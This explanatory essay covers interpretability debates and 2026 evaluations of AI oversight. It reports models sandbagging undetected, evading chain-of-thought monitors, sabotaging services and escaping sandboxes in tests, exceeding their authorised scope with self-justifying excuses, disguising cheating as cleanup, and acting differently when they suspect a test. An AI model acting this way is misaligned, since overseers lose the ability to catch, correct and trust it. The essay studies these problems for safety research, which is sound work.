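Segerie thinks the plan to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones is doomed. If researchers find a feature that responds to guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising guns. He compares features to atoms, since it is hard to tell from a substance's atoms whether it is poisonous. Some of a system's reasoning may also be outside the network, for example when an AI looks up instructions in a book and follows them.

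He also quotes a harder problem from Evan Hubinger. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan for seizing it. It may behave well because pleasing whoever is in charge is generally a good way to gain influence. Even a perfect inspection would then find no plan, because none would exist until the opportunity came. This is a strong objection to a single inspection before release, but a weaker one to a probe that runs while the model is working, since the probe might catch the plan as it formed.

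Hubinger ranked interpretability tools in eight levels, with only the top two offering any defence against deception, and in 2023 Segerie put the field at level two. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* calls this out of date, citing a 2025 OpenAI paper in which researchers compared GPT-4o with a version that exploited flaws in its rewards. Both scored 0% for misalignment on the main behavioural test, but an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active in the version that cheated. However, the researchers already knew which version cheated, and an active feature isn't proof of deceit.

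Segerie and Hubinger disagree about which kind of legibility to pursue. Segerie prefers reading models' chains of thought to interpretability. He put the chance that advanced models will keep reasoning in largely readable English at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the idea, put it at 20%. Hubinger replied that methods other than interpretability are even harder to make work against deception, because a model need not write its deception down legibly.

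Segerie made the more basic objection that governance should take priority over interpretability. He wrote that "there is a level of coordination above which we don't die", whereas even perfect interpretability would leave people in danger from misuse or careless developers. He also thought too many people were joining the field. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. Someone who had run the programme replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, and that participants had often chosen interpretability because they had spent time around people who worked on it.

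Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, agreed that too many junior people were probably choosing interpretability, but he strongly disagreed with how Segerie judged it. Ngo argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research. Segerie has a point, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind offers a way to answer it. Shah wants researchers to try their methods on practical tasks, because people who don't really understand a model will fail at them, but he doesn't demand a detailed route from today's work to a future benefit.

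Later work has weakened one of Segerie's narrower claims, that interpretability had been mostly useless for learning new facts about the world. His example was a study of the chess program AlphaZero that found only concepts people already had. By 2025, Amodei could cite papers in which interpretability helped explain patterns that AI had found in DNA and protein data. In a later review of his own essay, Segerie says that some of its claims are "now incorrect" and that he has become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, though sparse autoencoders have a mixed record at best. He still stands by his view of what the community's priorities should be.

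People who would put other work first may still want somebody to do this research. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts considers the view that researchers should improve models now and leave deeper analysis for later. He grants that caution about over-investing may be reasonable, but says that if he held this view, he would hope someone else was doing the opposite.

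### Several imperfect safeguards

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, and he explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He tentatively takes "highly reliable" to mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current line of research can provide that for a superintelligent system. Nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be sure they hadn't missed any deception.

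A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and discarding the rest. Others replied that explanations so far had covered perhaps 20% to 50% of tiny parts of models, and that today's tools can carry along information nobody has understood.

Some pessimists think inspection must fail in principle, since a network could contain a mechanism too well hidden for any feasible method to detect. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that training won't necessarily produce such a network even if one is possible. Training finds things that networks can learn step by step, and a perfectly disguised mechanism may not be among them. This is a fair reply to the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't help Nanda reach 99.9%.

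He proposes combining methods instead. Three methods that each caught 90% of deceptive models would together catch 99.9% if their errors were independent, which is doubtful. He wants to include some methods that never look at activations. For example, researchers could edit a model's chain of thought so that it concludes it isn't being tested, or question many copies that can't coordinate, then compare their answers. He probably wouldn't choose interpretability first for early powerful systems, because he thinks reading the chain of thought offers easier gains. But he told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

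One researcher who commented on Nanda's essay would put AI control first, which is work on preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. The researcher mostly assumes that nobody can read the system's thoughts, and relies on limits to what it can do. Developers might also want to convince others that a model is deceptive, or to get useful work out of a model they know is scheming. The researcher thinks interpretability doesn't obviously help much with either.

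That is a good reason not to make everything depend on interpretability. But control can depend on legibility too. A developer who relies on a model being unable to do something has to know that it really is unable, since a model could fake this by sandbagging.

### Could understanding AI also speed it up?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports interpretability but thinks its success could be dangerous. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he predicts that a field good enough to matter would start finding "serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) notes that models are harder to improve when people don't understand them. A tool that explains why a model fails could help a developer make that model more capable.

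*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) documents an example of interpretability research informing the design of more efficient language models. In December 2022, researchers published H3, a design for language models that can handle longer texts. They drew on Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In an ordinary Transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. In H3 it grows as n log n, where n is the text's length, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation. A related design, Hyena, also drew on the induction-head research.

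How much this matters depends on whether such designs improve the best models. Commenters on the case study said that, as far as they knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had done so by 2023. One added that interpretability had improved alignment just as little, and could name only one new method, an early form of steering. Segerie mentions another possible influence on capabilities. Researchers made models run faster with a technique very similar to one from interpretability, but their paper didn't cite the interpretability work.

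Developers have found most improvements to their models by trying changes and keeping what worked. This gets harder as models become more expensive to train, so developers may look to interpretability for ideas more than they have in the past.

One commenter expects interpretability to help capabilities more than safety, because more people work on capabilities and the problems there are easier. Another points out that this doesn't follow. If developers have many ways to make a model stronger but no workable way to make it safe, one more capabilities method may add little, while the first workable safety method would be very valuable. People on both sides could accept research aimed at narrow safety questions, such as what a model values, since its results would be less useful for building stronger models.

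Soares doesn't ask the whole field to stop publishing. In 2023 he guessed that the field wasn't yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. He proposed that researchers share sensitive findings within a network of people who commit not to use them to advance capabilities, and he considered it far more important to stop publishing direct work on capabilities. Olah has said that Anthropic decides case by case what to publish, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and that it formally reviews difficult cases.

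Secrecy would do the most harm if interpretability improves the way software does, through thousands of small fixes by its users. A commenter on Soares's post would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let every developer look inside their own models. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the tools would reveal and whether developers would act on what they found.

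### Seeing a dangerous aim and removing it

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people could see a dangerous aim in an AI without knowing how to remove it, and that AI development should stop. Training the model until the warning sign disappears may only teach it to hide the aim. Yudkowsky made this point earlier in a list of reasons he expects AI to kill everyone: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

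Starting again may not work either. Segerie quotes another researcher, Charlie Steiner, who says training a new model isn't like flipping a coin again after it lands on tails. If developers don't know what went wrong the first time, the next attempt will probably go wrong in the same way.

Seeing a fault sometimes leads people to its cause, as it did with the Russian answers, and a developer can correct bad training examples without teaching a model to hide anything. But bad translations are a much easier problem than an aim that develops gradually during reinforcement learning, and one success with translations is little evidence that the same approach would work on such an aim.

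The case for stopping also depends on whether developers will get useful practice before mistakes become fatal. In her review of the book, Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier writes that most researchers who worry about AI are less convinced than its authors that a single system will suddenly become able to defeat all of humanity. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says that the book's story depends on a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. Without one, developers could find and fix dangerous aims in weaker models first. A commenter on her review replies that MIRI mainly objects that gradual approaches solve the wrong problem, so more engineering experience with current AI may not help.

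Transparency could still help people who want development to stop. Nanda's list includes the idea that exposing a seemingly aligned model as deceptive would make it easier to agree on a slowdown. Segerie likes the idea but says interpretability isn't the only way to expose such a model. People didn't need to look inside a model to notice the attacks by OpenAI's agents, for example. Visible misconduct may also persuade people better than a reading of activations, which most of them couldn't check.

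Internal evidence would be more useful for checking a company's claim that an attack was only a misconfigured test. It could also help people decide when it was safe to resume development. Rival developers might find an agreement to stop easier to trust if they could inspect each other's models, although this wouldn't reveal a model that somebody was training in secret.

Poor tools could weaken the case for stopping. If an unreliable test found nothing wrong, a company could use the result to justify going ahead. Segerie worries about this false sense of control, and about safety research that mainly makes the race to build AI look respectable.

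### People who need an explanation now

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions and campaigns for accountability, objects to how longtermists set priorities. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks. But they argue that if someone multiplies even a 1% chance of disaster by a virtually infinite number of future people, the result will outweigh any present injustice. They also object that the 1% comes from expert opinion, and that the calculation lets a large enough benefit outweigh rights. They conclude that people working on present and distant harms can't cooperate properly while "one framework is designed to override the other".

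The case for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on future generations, so part of this objection fails against it. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives. But this calculation still depends on the 1% estimate, and it won't persuade someone who thinks rights shouldn't be included in such calculations.

Loi and colleagues also suggest that violations of human rights could erode democracy, and that weakened democracies might then fail to coordinate against threats to human survival. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect such routes to disaster, but say this needs empirical study. If they are right, longtermists have their own reasons to fund accountable institutions. Segerie starts from a fear of extinction and reaches a similar priority, more work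 on governance.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and others argue that people subject to automated power are owed explanations now, a claim that doesn't depend on any forecast. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of their religion but tells them the reason was debt. The applicant might spend two years paying off debts and get refused again. A faithful explanation would help this person for the same reason it would help an overseer looking for an AI's hidden aims.

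Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the widely held view that machine learning has an important "black box problem". Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the next. But a refused borrower wants the reason for the decision, which doesn't require a complete account of anyone's brain. A loan officer can usually say which rule she applied, and a manager can check whether she applied it correctly and overrule her if she didn't.

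The two groups would therefore want some of the same research, but not all of it:

| Work | Value to a refused borrower | Value against hidden aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests for influences that a model doesn't mention | High: they can expose discrimination | High: a hidden aim is one such influence |
| Faithful explanations of single decisions | High: they show what to correct or contest | Moderate: one decision may not reveal an aim |
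| Detecting whether a model knows it is in a test | Low, unless a lender's model behaves better under audit | High |
| A right to appeal to someone who can reverse the decision | High | Low if the harm is irreversible |

The borrower may not need new research if the bank can switch to the kind of simple rules Rudin favours. AlgorithmWatch also works on problems that reading a model's activations would not reveal. It develops ways to assess how AI affects fundamental rights, and investigates the conditions of the workers who train AI and the spread of data centres across Europe. When it studied regional elections in Germany, it found that AI companies' safeguards against election misinformation didn't properly protect regional candidates.

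Loi and colleagues accept that work on present and long-term harms could in theory inform each other. The loan experiment is a practical example, because it measured an unstated influence that nobody had planted. People studying deception could test their methods on cases like it before relying on those methods to find a hidden aim.

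## Will more capable models still reason in words?

A chain of thought that shows no dangerous reasoning is good evidence of safety only if the model couldn't have done such reasoning without writing it down and can't easily control what it writes. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that these conditions might not last. If more capable models no longer meet them, monitoring chains of thought will reveal less, and developers will need other evidence, such as readings of activations, before they can trust those models. This matters especially to longtermists, because the systems they fear most are more capable than any that exist now.

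### Two proxies for a model's ability to hide its reasoning

Researchers seldom know whether a model has an aim of its own, so they cannot directly measure how well it would conceal one. They measure two simpler abilities instead.

No-CoT capability is what a model can solve without writing out any reasoning ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought"). To measure it, researchers turn off the reasoning, require an immediate answer, and find the hardest problems the model still gets right. They often express the result as a time horizon. A horizon of ten minutes means the model solves half the problems that take a skilled person ten minutes.

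The other is CoT controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its own reasoning. A researcher might ask the model to solve a chemistry problem while reasoning only in lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought in which the model complies.

A model with high no-CoT capability could do more of its thinking without writing it down, and one with high controllability has more control over what it does write. Neither ability shows that a model would use it against its overseers.

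### Low control in March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing test with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. Across 13 reasoning models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the task.

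OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents this as reassuring, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase may also be unable to disguise it. The trends were fairly reassuring too. Larger models had somewhat more control, but the effect tapered off with size, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Training a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, on maths with reinforcement learning cut its control score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

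OpenAI acknowledged limits to these findings. The tests covered a narrow range of instructions and measured how well models obeyed a user, whereas the worry is about a model that pursues its own aims. The researchers also didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. They called the test a "canary", meaning an early warning, and said the company would publish scores for its new leading models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

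### GPT-6 Astra

The warning came six months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives these scores for chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra tends to write short chains, which are easier to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length to keep brevity from inflating Astra's lead. For the same reason, the 60.9% isn't directly comparable with the 15.4% maximum from March. The rise appeared in all three of OpenAI's question sets and in all eight types of instruction.

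One physics question included an instruction to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout the reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether to follow the instruction, then did not follow it. Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of prose. Astra alternated its letters from the first word and continued through several lines of algebra. All three got the answer right.

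The UK's AISI also tested Astra before its release. In AISI's controllability test, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. AISI put Astra's time horizon on competition maths without chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.6 minutes for Sol, the previous model, though it cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 other benchmarks to produce an independent estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because the benchmarks had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The maths result could be somewhat inflated, but this second estimate makes it unlikely that the whole jump came from problems Astra had already seen.

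Astra's chains of thought are also a little harder to read than those of earlier models. AISI could generally understand them, but they are more compressed and more often contain phrases whose meaning is unclear.

### What a monitor loses

Both proxies could worsen without making monitors less effective, so OpenAI also ran its monitorability tests on Astra. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol for most chain lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when Astra's chains were long.

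In two tests, a gap remained between the written reasoning and what influenced the answer. One test used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that appeared independent of it. The reasoning in the other test, about a loan decision, had the same fault. Longer reasoning doesn't help much if it still leaves out the influence.

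Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. But some of the improvement came from quirks in the tests. Monitors that read everything did worse overall.

OpenAI doesn't know why control rose. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought in training, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the difference in controllability. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo's fell.

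The results started a public argument. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change. OpenAI did report the change in detail. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after the system card, Pachocki writes that the company can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring.

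Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests.

### What monitors still catch

The most discouraging results come from tests in which researchers told Astra to misbehave and, in most cases, to avoid detection. OpenAI compared monitors that read only the chain with monitors that also read the actions:

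| What Astra was told to do | Monitor reads the chain only | Monitor reads the chain and the actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack a decoy server | Caught every attack until Astra learned of the monitor, then fewer | Caught every attack |
| Sabotage copies of OpenAI's own services | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Missed almost nothing |
| Break out of a restricted environment | Missed some attempts, mainly when Astra reasoned briefly | Missed nothing |
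| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose | Caught fewer than 11%, compared with nearly 100% for Sol | Caught close to none |
| Fail coding tasks on purpose | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

A monitor can catch an attack or a break-out even when the model's chain of thought reveals nothing, because both require actions that look bad. Deliberate failure, or sandbagging, looks like an honest mistake. The chain of thought is the best place to tell the two apart, but Astra's chains were least informative about this. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

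The sandbagging figures in the last column make the fuller record look worse than it is. They come from the general monitor OpenAI uses in its own operations, which wasn't looking for sandbagging in particular and also caught almost none of Sol's deliberate failures on the questions about dangerous knowledge. The sabotage result makes the fuller record look better than it is, because it comes from a monitor that OpenAI tuned to miss as little as possible, with little concern for false alarms, which could be very numerous in ordinary use. The system OpenAI actually runs sometimes failed to rate the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the security team.

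The best evidence that monitoring still works comes from a test in which OpenAI asked Astra to work secretly on maths problems while doing a coding job. OpenAI chose problems that Astra could solve only by reasoning for between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a monitor that read everything always noticed the secret work. Astra apparently can't hide long reasoning inside text about something else, so OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

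This limit will become less useful if models keep getting better at working without a chain of thought, because they will be capable of more kinds of misbehaviour without one. It also covers less than it seems to, because a model can need its chain of thought for a task but not for the part that an overseer cares about, as Bürger and colleagues' medical cases showed.

Giving a monitor more to read doesn't always help, either. Exame gives further details of the simulation in which a monitor missed far more violations when it saw the reasoning as well as the actions. AISI had used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra's violations, and it notes that models from one family may share blind spots. It wasn't free to use another company's model because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full chains only with OpenAI's models. OpenAI hasn't said how many records the comparison covered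 or why the monitor got worse, so the result is a warning about this pair of models and doesn't establish a general rate.

All of these tests measure what Astra can do when told to. OpenAI found that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, which is part of why it released the model. But OpenAI also says it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it doesn't specify, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

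### Claude Mythos 5.2 suspects a test

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model on 9 November. Fable has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions voiced suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models. According to Anthropic, their conduct in tests is therefore a less reliable guide to their conduct in real use.

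This difficulty makes one of Mythos 5.2's best results hard to interpret. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate could mean that Anthropic trained the model to respect limits, or that the model behaved well because it thought someone was watching.

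Anthropic knows that Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested because the model put the suspicion into words. With Claude Opus 4.6, researchers often had to look for the same suspicion in the activations. Reasoning hasn't disappeared from the text in Mythos 5.2's case, but researchers can learn from readable reasoning that a test has a problem without learning what the test would have found if the model had believed the situation was real.

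The problem extends beyond Anthropic. According to Exame, OpenAI found in November that six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it examined. Models seem to distinguish that test from real work fairly well, though they also often suspect an evaluation during real work.

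### Four causes

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which OpenAI published on 10 November, examines whether pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data change the two proxies. It covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site Inc. Russia.

**Pretraining.** Models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

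(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4, which means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

Better prediction would plausibly bring more silent reasoning. People often write down a result without the working, so a model that predicts the result has to do some of the working in a single pass. If this is the main cause, it will be hard to remove, because developers want lower perplexity from pretraining.

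In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's perplexity figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Astra's jump in silent reasoning came during that improvement. However, OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

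**Architecture.** Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. The design that has caused the most concern is recurrent depth, in which a model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If a 60-layer model runs its whole block of layers 8 times, the 60 steps it can take between tokens become

60 layers × 8 runs = 480 steps.

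An ordinary 60-layer model takes 1,000 tokens to complete the chain of 60,000 steps. The looped model would take 125, so a monitor might get an eighth as much text for the same amount of serial computation. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the repeated layers use the same weights each time and may do less useful work than new layers would.

Recurrent depth is a limited form of latent reasoning, since the model still writes a token after every 480 steps. A more radical design would feed the final activations back in as the next input without choosing a word. After 100 such rounds, a 60-layer model could have taken 6,000 steps without writing anything. A developer could let the model continue for any number of rounds, and a monitor that reads text would have nothing to check until the model stopped.

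GPT-6 Astra is the only leading deployed model known to use recurrent depth. OpenAI says it uses only a little and that the effect on monitorability is small. Astra still writes chains of thought that AISI can mostly follow, and it still needs them for hard problems. The evidence doesn't support the much stronger rumour, which spread when Astra's recurrent depth became public in September 2026, that the model thinks in "neuralese", a private language of activations. Outsiders can only guess whether the current Claude and Gemini models use recurrent depth, because Anthropic and Google don't publish their full designs.

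In the system card, OpenAI ruled out architecture as the reason for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but not as a reason for its greater ability to do without one. Extra loops would be expected to improve the second ability.

The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, which agrees with what happened to Astra but not with the March result for OLMo. Chain length may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason for longer, and longer chains are harder to control, so a model's overall score could fall even if its control over chains of any given length didn't. OLMo was also a small model trained with reinforcement learning only on maths, while Astra's training was much broader.

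Training on text written by other models can increase controllability too. If one model controls its reasoning well, the next may learn to do the same by imitating its output. The effect could build up over generations without any developer intending it, and it would be hard to notice in a single training run.

Pachocki and colleagues call both measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past monitors. The researchers also say that being able to change a chain doesn't prove an intention to deceive. And a model that can solve half-hour maths problems without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily plan a theft of its own weights that way, because such a plan depends on what the model finds out along the way.

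The researchers nevertheless expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. OpenAI relies heavily on this kind of monitoring, so it has little reason to exaggerate the decline. Three of the four causes are things developers already do to make models more capable and have no obvious reason to stop doing.

### The experts' forecast

AISI had reached a similar conclusion before Astra appeared. For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Jordan Taylor, Max Heitmann and colleagues at the institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the published research. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, some already under way. No single one is certain, but considering them together, the researchers expected current oversight to erode unless someone intervenes.

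Taylor and colleagues look beyond the chain of thought to how AI systems store memories and exchange messages, which most now do in text. Future systems might instead store memories as lists of numbers, or keep adjusting their weights between jobs. An overseer could then read every chain of thought and still not know what the system had carried over from earlier jobs.

The researchers rate each problem for severity and likelihood. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem becomes as serious as they describe before AI fully automates AI research. These ratings are judgments, not measurements. The experts disagreed on some of the most important points, including whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning, how far models will come to use concepts that people don't have, and whether training a model to be honest in tests would make it honest in real use.

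Taylor personally thinks oversight was still fairly good in the spring of 2026, but that researchers may have been working under unusually easy conditions. Some commercial products had begun using simple probes, but more advanced methods of reading a model's internals weren't ready to replace written reasoning as a means of oversight. Taylor and colleagues therefore want developers to track and report changes that affect oversight, design systems so that overseers keep the access they have, and invest in replacements before they need them.

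### Training a model to write more informative chains

Developers may also be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

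I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

H(Y) is the uncertainty before reading the chain, and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty left afterwards, both in bits. Suppose a loan model approves half its applicants. A clerk who hasn't read the chain has 1 bit of uncertainty about each verdict. If the chain always lets the clerk predict the verdict with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain provides about 0.53 bits of information. A chain that was equally likely to come before either verdict would provide none.

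The researchers tried this on three models whose chains they had deliberately made less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from models whose chains had not been made less monitorable. The method needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour and no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach a model to satisfy a particular monitor.

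Rewarding a chain of thought for predicting the model's output puts training pressure on the chain, which OpenAI has promised not to do with its leading models. A chain can also predict an output without giving the real reason for it. If a loan model wrote about heavy debt before every rejection, the text would earn a high reward, even when the model had rejected the applicant because of religion.

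## Does a readable decision let people judge it by human values?

Even if developers solved that problem, and a loan model's chain of thought always gave the real reason for its decision, someone at the bank would still have to judge whether the reason was good. That person would need a standard, and would have to apply it to a text that might be very persuasive.

### Astra and the limits of its task

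Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AISI watched how the model behaved in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise gave Astra certain systems to attack, called its scope. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it couldn't harm anyone, and the tests ran without the classifiers that normally block such activity.

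Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

OpenAI reports that in a group of runs chosen as likely to lead Astra out of scope, readers of its chain of thought could see it considering the scope every time. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Its reasoning sometimes included a note that the reply was automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Astra therefore took the most visible care over its limits, but it also broke them most often.

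Astra had reasons, too. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, it justified going ahead by claiming that the attack wasn't dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it. The second claim had something to it, because the original instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds. AISI therefore tried stating the limits more explicitly. Financial Express reports one comparison and OpenAI's system card another, from a separate set of runs:

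| Source | Original instructions | Explicit limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's system card | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Financial Express | 26 of 50 runs (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

The starting rates differ too much to combine, but both fell steeply. Most of the violations therefore happened where the instructions were unclear, and someone reading the reasoning would have to decide whether "nobody forbade it" is an acceptable excuse. A company that hired a human security tester would probably not accept it. The few remaining cases are easier to judge, since Astra had a clear rule and broke it.

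Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets weren't real, the results would be much weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. But models can be wrong about this. According to OpenAI's card, in earlier security incidents other companies' models incorrectly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then went out of scope. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one of its own routine cyber evaluations, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A reader can easily understand a sentence such as "this is only a simulation", but can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model acted because it believed this or was making an excuse.

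### A monitor that did worse with more to read

In the AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked GPT-6 Astra's records for violations. It missed 19% of them when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports this comparison without the number of records.

If the percentages are rounded and the monitor was given the same records both times, there were at least 37 violations, the smallest number that gives both percentages. With 37, the monitor would have missed 7 the first time and 19 the second. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the records weren't near copies of one another.

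One possible explanation is that Astra's reasons convinced the monitor. OpenAI saw something similar in its own tests. Researchers had told Astra to secretly run a model where nobody was monitoring it, and Astra did so during genuine benchmark work, describing the change as a narrow and permitted test. A specialised monitor that read everything didn't rate this as suspicious enough to flag. In another test, on coding tasks that were impossible without cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. The milder wording helped Astra get past the monitor, though OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate disguise.

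Long reasoning can also lead a monitor to make mistakes. In a test of whether models obtained consent before acting, OpenAI traced two of the monitor's misses to Sol's long chains of thought, which made it hard for the monitor to determine whether approval had come before the code ran. Two models from one family may also share blind spots, and these could include what they treat as permitted. Exame reports that AISI believes its evaluations were less effective and harder to compare because it had to use only OpenAI's models for this work.

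The monitor may also have become more lenient in general, and so raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI usually scores a monitor by multiplying the share of violations it catches by the share of harmless records it clears. The monitor with the reasoning would score 0.49 even if it cleared every harmless record. The action-only monitor caught 81% of violations, so fewer false alarms could make up for the extra misses only if that monitor had wrongly flagged about 40% or more of harmless records (1 − 0.49 / 0.81).

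Elsewhere, reading the reasoning has usually helped, as it did in OpenAI's standard tests. Exame also cites work presented at the ICML conference in which the reasoning revealed problems that weren't visible in the actions. Many of those tests concern a factual question, such as whether the model used a hint or cheated on a test, and the reasoning often contains something close to a confession. Whether Astra exceeded its authority is partly a matter of interpretation, so its reasoning can serve as an argument that it acted properly. This would explain the difference, though AISI's comparison can't confirm it.

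AISI found in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. The models also didn't reliably admit it when asked.

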